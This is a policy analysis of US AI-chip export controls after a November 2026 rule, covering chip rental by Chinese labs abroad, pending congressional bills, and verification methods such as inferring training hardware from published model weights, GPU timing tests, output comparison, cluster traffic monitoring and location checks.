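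BIS's May 2026 guidance allows "bona fide operators of data centers" to keep using chips they already have until further notice, provided they otherwise follow the regulations. Propst, Capobianco and colleagues, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, take this to mean that such use wouldn't violate General Prohibition Ten. But a subsidiary that had hidden its Chinese parent from the seller would have trouble presenting itself as bona fide, and the guidance doesn't excuse the original sale.

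Since 19 November, the exporter has needed a licence for two further reasons: the chips are going to Malaysia, and the data center will give a Chinese company a large amount of computing power.

#### Chips rented from a Malaysian-owned cloud

The date matters most in this case because, before 19 November, the Malaysian company could usually import the chips and rent them to the Chinese lab without a licence. To show a violation, an investigator would have had to prove more than the import and rental, such as a military purpose the exporter knew about.

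A data center built for one Chinese tenant is a harder case. The 2023 requirement covers chips "for" a company headquartered in China, and BIS's guidance doesn't state that the company has to own them, so BIS might argue that chips bought to fill such a tenant's order always needed a licence. This question could end up in court, since Morrison Foerster's lawyers write that the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier remote-access deployments.

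If the Malaysian company bought the chips today, the exporter would need a licence and would be liable for shipping them without one. If the company already had the chips and started renting them to the lab today, the company itself would need the licence. An investigator would have to show how much computing power the lab received and that the exporter or cloud company knew the customer was Chinese. The lab could also be liable if it knowingly helped cause the violation, for instance by renting through a shell company.

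The same limit applies in countries outside the five on BIS's list. ByteDance's subsidiary rents more than 2,000 B200s in Norway, which comes to at least 72 million TPP, six times the limit. Unless the recommender exemption applies, the data center's operator would apparently need a licence by February.

#### Chips rented in the United States

Using chips in an American data center doesn't involve exporting, re-exporting or transferring them within a foreign country. The 2023 requirement applies only to destinations outside the US, and the new rule targets overseas data centers. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

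Sending the finished weights to China probably wouldn't need a licence either. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled some model weights, but BIS never enforced it and has now removed the category that covered them. Nobody would be liable unless an investigator found some other violation, such as the provider knowingly supporting a military-intelligence project or the chips later leaving the country without a required licence.

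Oddly, this means a lab renting 2,000 GB200s in Malaysia would now need its provider to have a licence, while the same lab could rent them in Texas without one. The US government can at least inspect an American data center more easily.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could change this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority to control remote use of chips. BIS could then restrict the service itself, even without a shipment or change of use to regulate. That authority could extend to Chinese customers of American data centers, but they wouldn't need a licence until BIS wrote rules requiring one.

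The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It hasn't become law, and on 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending. Since BIS has now restricted overseas rental under its existing powers, the bill would mainly affect data centers in the US and make the November rule harder to challenge or repeal.

### Early effects of the rule

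Chinese companies warned of delays almost immediately. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the restrictions set "everyone back in China", and the company said its next generation of Hunyuan models could take longer to develop. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company might reduce its long-term target for building data centers. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) also reports that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance.

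These are forecasts and postponed deals, so they don't yet show how much Chinese AI development will slow. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, estimates that overseas data centers supply about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing power. The companies could lose more than this existing capacity, because it was growing quickly. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected overseas capacity to rise from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

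Suppliers have pulled back too. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that some data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The rule is probably only one cause of these moves, since Nvidia was also dealing with the smuggling scandal and its board had set up a committee to oversee export compliance.

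Among the four labs in DePue's finding, Moonshot and MiniMax may be hit hardest. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that start-ups like these are especially vulnerable because they would have to rent computing power from their rivals. Moonshot has already dropped its Indonesian deal. Buying Chinese chips isn't a quick alternative because, according to Ho, buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the newest ones.

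### What an investigator could take from a fingerprint

A Blackwell fingerprint would give an investigator a reason to ask where a lab got its chips, and some help in checking the answer. If Moonshot said it had trained K3 on rented B300s, that claim wouldn't match the model's 152-SM reading. The mismatch would be larger if a lab said it had used only H800s, which aren't Blackwell chips.

The fingerprint wouldn't show any of the facts that separate the four cases, such as where the chips are, who owns them or what the seller knew. It also doesn't identify individual chips, so an investigator couldn't use it to look up a serial number or an export record. For a rented cluster, the investigator would also need the provider's records to show that the lab's use exceeded 12 million TPP, because DePue's chip counts are too uncertain to settle a close case.

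Release dates will become less useful as well. The six existing models predate the new rule, but a model released in spring 2027 with a Blackwell fingerprint could have been trained before 19 November, during the 90-day period for existing data centers, or afterward under a licence. It could also have been trained in the United States, where the lab usually wouldn't need a licence.

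## Using published weights to check chip export controls

DePue tested labs that had no reason to expect it. A government that wanted to use his method regularly would have to judge it on four counts:

- Detection: does it reveal the use of restricted chips, and soon enough to act?
- Attribution: does it show who used the chips, who supplied them and where they are?
- Resistance to concealment: does it still work on a lab that knows about it?
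- False accusations: how often would it cast suspicion on a company that broke no rule?

### Detection and timing

If a published model has a readable trace, weight forensics can distinguish Hopper from Blackwell chips with almost no risk of a chance match. The test needs no inspector, informant or help from the lab. Anyone, including the lab, can repeat it, but not everyone can check the intelligence behind the US officials' claims.

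The method works only on published models that still have a readable trace, and, as Antipov notes, a missing fingerprint doesn't show what hardware a lab used. A government could therefore use the method to find suspicious cases, but not to certify that a lab had followed the rules.

The evidence also comes late. DePue published almost seven months after DeepSeek released its V4 models. Now that the code is public, a government could test a new model within days of its release, but a three-month training run would already be over. A fingerprint can therefore prompt an investigation, but it cannot stop a shipment of chips as a customs officer can.

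The method is more useful for reconstructing a timeline. Shipping records can show when chips moved, but not when a lab began using them. A series of the lab's published models shows at least roughly when it switched to them.

### Attribution

The lab published the model under its own name, so the link to the developer is strong unless the lab built the model on another company's weights.

The method identifies the user of the chips but no one else involved, including the exporter, which is the company most likely to be liable.

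The fingerprints don't show how many chips were used either, so DePue had to estimate the number separately. Antipov attributes to him estimates of about 4,500 GPUs for Kimi K3 and about 12,000 for all five runs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The published table gives lower numbers, including 2,000 to 3,000 for Kimi K3. Antipov may have read an earlier version of the report, which would explain the 12,000 figure. The fingerprints are compatible with either set of numbers.

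### Concealment and false accusations

A developer who knows about the method can avoid leaving the trace. This is the method's most serious weakness as a long-term check, because labs with export violations to hide have the strongest reason to learn about it.

The method could lead to a false accusation if it identified the wrong chip. This seems unlikely, although DePue hasn't excluded AMD for five of the six models. The much larger risk is that the method correctly identifies a Blackwell chip that the lab used legally, because before 19 November 2026 a Chinese lab could usually rent Blackwell chips abroad without anyone needing a licence. This was common enough that a government that treated every Blackwell fingerprint as proof of smuggling would probably often be wrong.

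### Methods that answer other questions

Researchers have proposed several other ways to check what AI chips are doing. Most provide information that weights can't, but they need more cooperation.

| Method | What it can show | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight forensics | Which type of chip generated a published model's starting values | Nobody |
| Timing tests | Which type of chip a data center is running, and roughly where | The data center's operator |
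| Output comparison | Which hardware and settings produced a model's results | Often the developer |
| Traffic monitoring | Whether a cluster has done undeclared work | The cluster's operator |
| Location checks | Whether an exported chip is still where it should be | The chip's owner and usually its maker |

#### Timing tests on a physical chip

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a test that a customer can run on a rented GPU without special access. A small program measures how many clock cycles each SM takes to fetch data from different parts of memory. The results form a map of the chip, with a row for each SM and a column for each memory region.

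The map was very stable during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a Blackwell gaming card. Fetch times averaged about 350 cycles and typically varied by 0.09 cycles. Alpay and Alpay then compared this card with an RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation card. They removed differences in overall speed and had a classifier match each of the 358 rows from the two maps to its most similar row, which assigned every row to the correct chip.

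The test reached 100 percent accuracy in telling apart two different products, which shows that it could catch a provider that swapped one product for another. Tracking smuggled chips would instead require telling one B200 from another, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier work by other researchers.

They also used memory timings to identify types of data-center chip. A B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and its 148 SMs fell into two groups of 74. Fetching data from the other half took 308 cycles instead of 278. The 132 SMs of an H200 fell into two groups of 66. DePue infers the same SM counts from weights, so an inspector with access to a cluster could check whether its chips match a model's fingerprint.

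The third part of the test estimates location. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometers per millisecond, and have to go there and back. So

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

The quickest reply from the B200 took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the chip within 79 kilometers of one measuring station. Combining measurements from 168 stations placed it within 44 kilometers of the data center the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations. The result depends on having stations nearby. In a test with 30 stations, the tightest limit on a Sofia machine's distance from a station was 3,168 kilometers, and the measurements couldn't rule out Reykjavik.

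An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows, so a quick reply to a station in Singapore is good evidence that the chip is near Singapore. A slow reply to a station in Beijing doesn't show that the chip is outside China, because the operator may have delayed it. The operator might also forward the test to another chip in a permitted country, but that chip's timing map should differ from the one inspectors have on file.

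Alpay and Alpay say the test is "not tamper-proof", because an operator can refuse to run it or cut the power. Smugglers would presumably refuse. The test also can't show who is using a chip, so a B200 in Malaysia could pass while a Chinese lab was using it to train a model.

#### Numerical differences in a model's outputs

Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers and in what order they add them. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example that comes down to this sum:

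65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001

When a chip adds 0.001 to a number as large as 65,504, it may round the small number away. In one such calculation, the exact answer is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 gives 0.0020, but an L40S, another Nvidia data-center GPU, gives 0. A language model does billions of additions, so the same model can give slightly different results on different chips.

These differences are useful as evidence because they are mostly consistent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which models gave bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stayed the same. If a rerun under the declared conditions gives a different result, something in the declaration is probably wrong.

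Running several streams of work on a GPU at once doesn't change the results. Compressing the weights with a different method changes the results enough that a checker can notice even on another type of chip. A checker can detect smaller differences, such as those caused by the order in which a chip adds numbers, only with the same hardware.

*Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, a 2025 paper by a group that includes researchers at Imperial College London, tests whether a model's outputs can be used to identify the GPU it ran on. With access to the model's internals, the method distinguished between GPUs with 83.9 to 100 percent accuracy. With only the model's inputs and outputs, it was at most about three times as accurate as random guessing.

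Output comparison could in principle cover models whose weights are private, which DePue's method can't examine. But it identifies the chips the model runs on now, and the lab may have trained the model on different ones.

Hawkeye, a program that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of certain Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary CPU, could help an auditor check the training itself. Badash and colleagues tested it on three GPU generations, including Hopper, and its results matched the GPUs' every time when multiplying 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. If a lab claimed to have used H800s, an auditor could in principle redo selected training steps using Hopper's arithmetic and compare the results. However, the lab would have to hand over training data and saved weights, and the published tests don't include Blackwell.

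#### Monitoring traffic in and out of a cluster

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording all data that enters or leaves a data center. Devices on its outside connections would turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the data changes but don't reveal it. The inspector would keep the hashes while the operator stored the data. The inspector could later pick some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the work the operator had declared.

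Under this arrangement, the operator must not be able to hide results in the traffic, and the inspector must not be able to extract the operator's secrets. Cankaya and colleagues use passive optical splitters, which let each side watch the other's equipment without interfering, and random numbers that the two sides generate together. Neither side then has to trust a processor the other supplied. Weight forensics avoids the secrecy problem because the lab has already published everything the inspector needs.

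The largest remaining leak is in the answers that a model sends to customers. Reruns can't yet reproduce every answer exactly, so an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Kimi K3's weights, at two bytes each, would take about 13 days. More exact reruns would reduce the leak.

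Nobody has yet built the full system, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration device in a few months. The system would also require physical monitoring of the site, and it would miss any cluster that inspectors don't know exists, such as a hidden data center in Inner Mongolia supplied by smugglers. It could be more useful at a declared data center in Malaysia, where the records might help show how much work the operator did for a Chinese lab, which is the quantity the new US rule depends on.

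### Location checks under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips haven't gone to a forbidden destination. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, and could choose among several methods, including inspections and location checks that use the timing of a chip's replies.

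A smuggler's easiest response to a location check is to keep the chip from replying. A June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would let the government require a report whenever a check fails to rule out that a chip has been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering. A chip's failure to reply could then also lead to an investigation.

Nvidia has objected to "kill switches" that could disable its chips remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids them. But the text it quotes says only that the law may not be read as requiring a kill switch, which is weaker than a ban.

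The industry has also questioned whether location checks would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account.

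Location checks also have technical weaknesses. They usually identify a chip by a secret key stored on it. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key, which would let another device answer in the chip's place. They propose identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead, and recognized individual GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

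Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a company might move incriminating hardware before inspectors arrive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests starting with location checks and following up suspicious results with a video or on-site inspection. IAPS also recommends checking who owns a buyer before any chips are shipped.

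A Blackwell fingerprint could be another trigger. If location checks accounted for nearly all legally exported Blackwell chips, and no data center had reported a lab as a customer, a fingerprint in that lab's new model would be much stronger evidence of smuggling than it is today. Location checks alone would not reveal that a lab was renting chips abroad, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

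Supporters of the Chip Security Act hope to include it in the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. On 3 December, Politico reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time (relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Even if the Act passes this month, its requirement may not take effect until late 2027 and would be hard to apply to chips already smuggled into China.

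### Effects on open release

Publishing weights now carries a risk that most labs probably hadn't considered. A fingerprint could bring a company to the attention of US investigators, who might restrict its access to American technology. Labs could respond by publishing fewer models or by making sure the ones they publish have no readable fingerprint. Publishing fewer would also hurt researchers and businesses that rely on open weights.

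No published source appears to make this argument about DePue's report. The closest is a US official's comment to Reuters in February, months before the report came out, that DeepSeek would probably remove signs of American chips. The argument and any reply to it are therefore predictions.

The first reply is that labs can't take back what they have already published. Many people have copies of the six models, so deleting the originals would only attract attention. Researchers can keep testing those copies with better methods, which might eventually settle whether AMD chips generated the starting weights of any of the five uncertain models. Any model in training on 12 November also already had its starting weights, so some releases in early 2027 may still have readable fingerprints.

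A lab would also lose much more by withholding its weights than by removing traces of its chips, because open release brings users, outside developers and publicity. It can keep all of these while publishing weights that don't identify its chips, so DePue's report seems more likely to lead labs to hide which chips they used than to stop releasing weights.

DePue gave up some of the method's future usefulness by publishing it so that anyone could test the evidence. A government could have used the method for longer by keeping it secret, but outsiders couldn't have checked its conclusions. If Blackwell fingerprints disappear from Chinese models in 2027, investigators will have trouble telling whether labs are hiding their hardware, following the new rule, or using different software.
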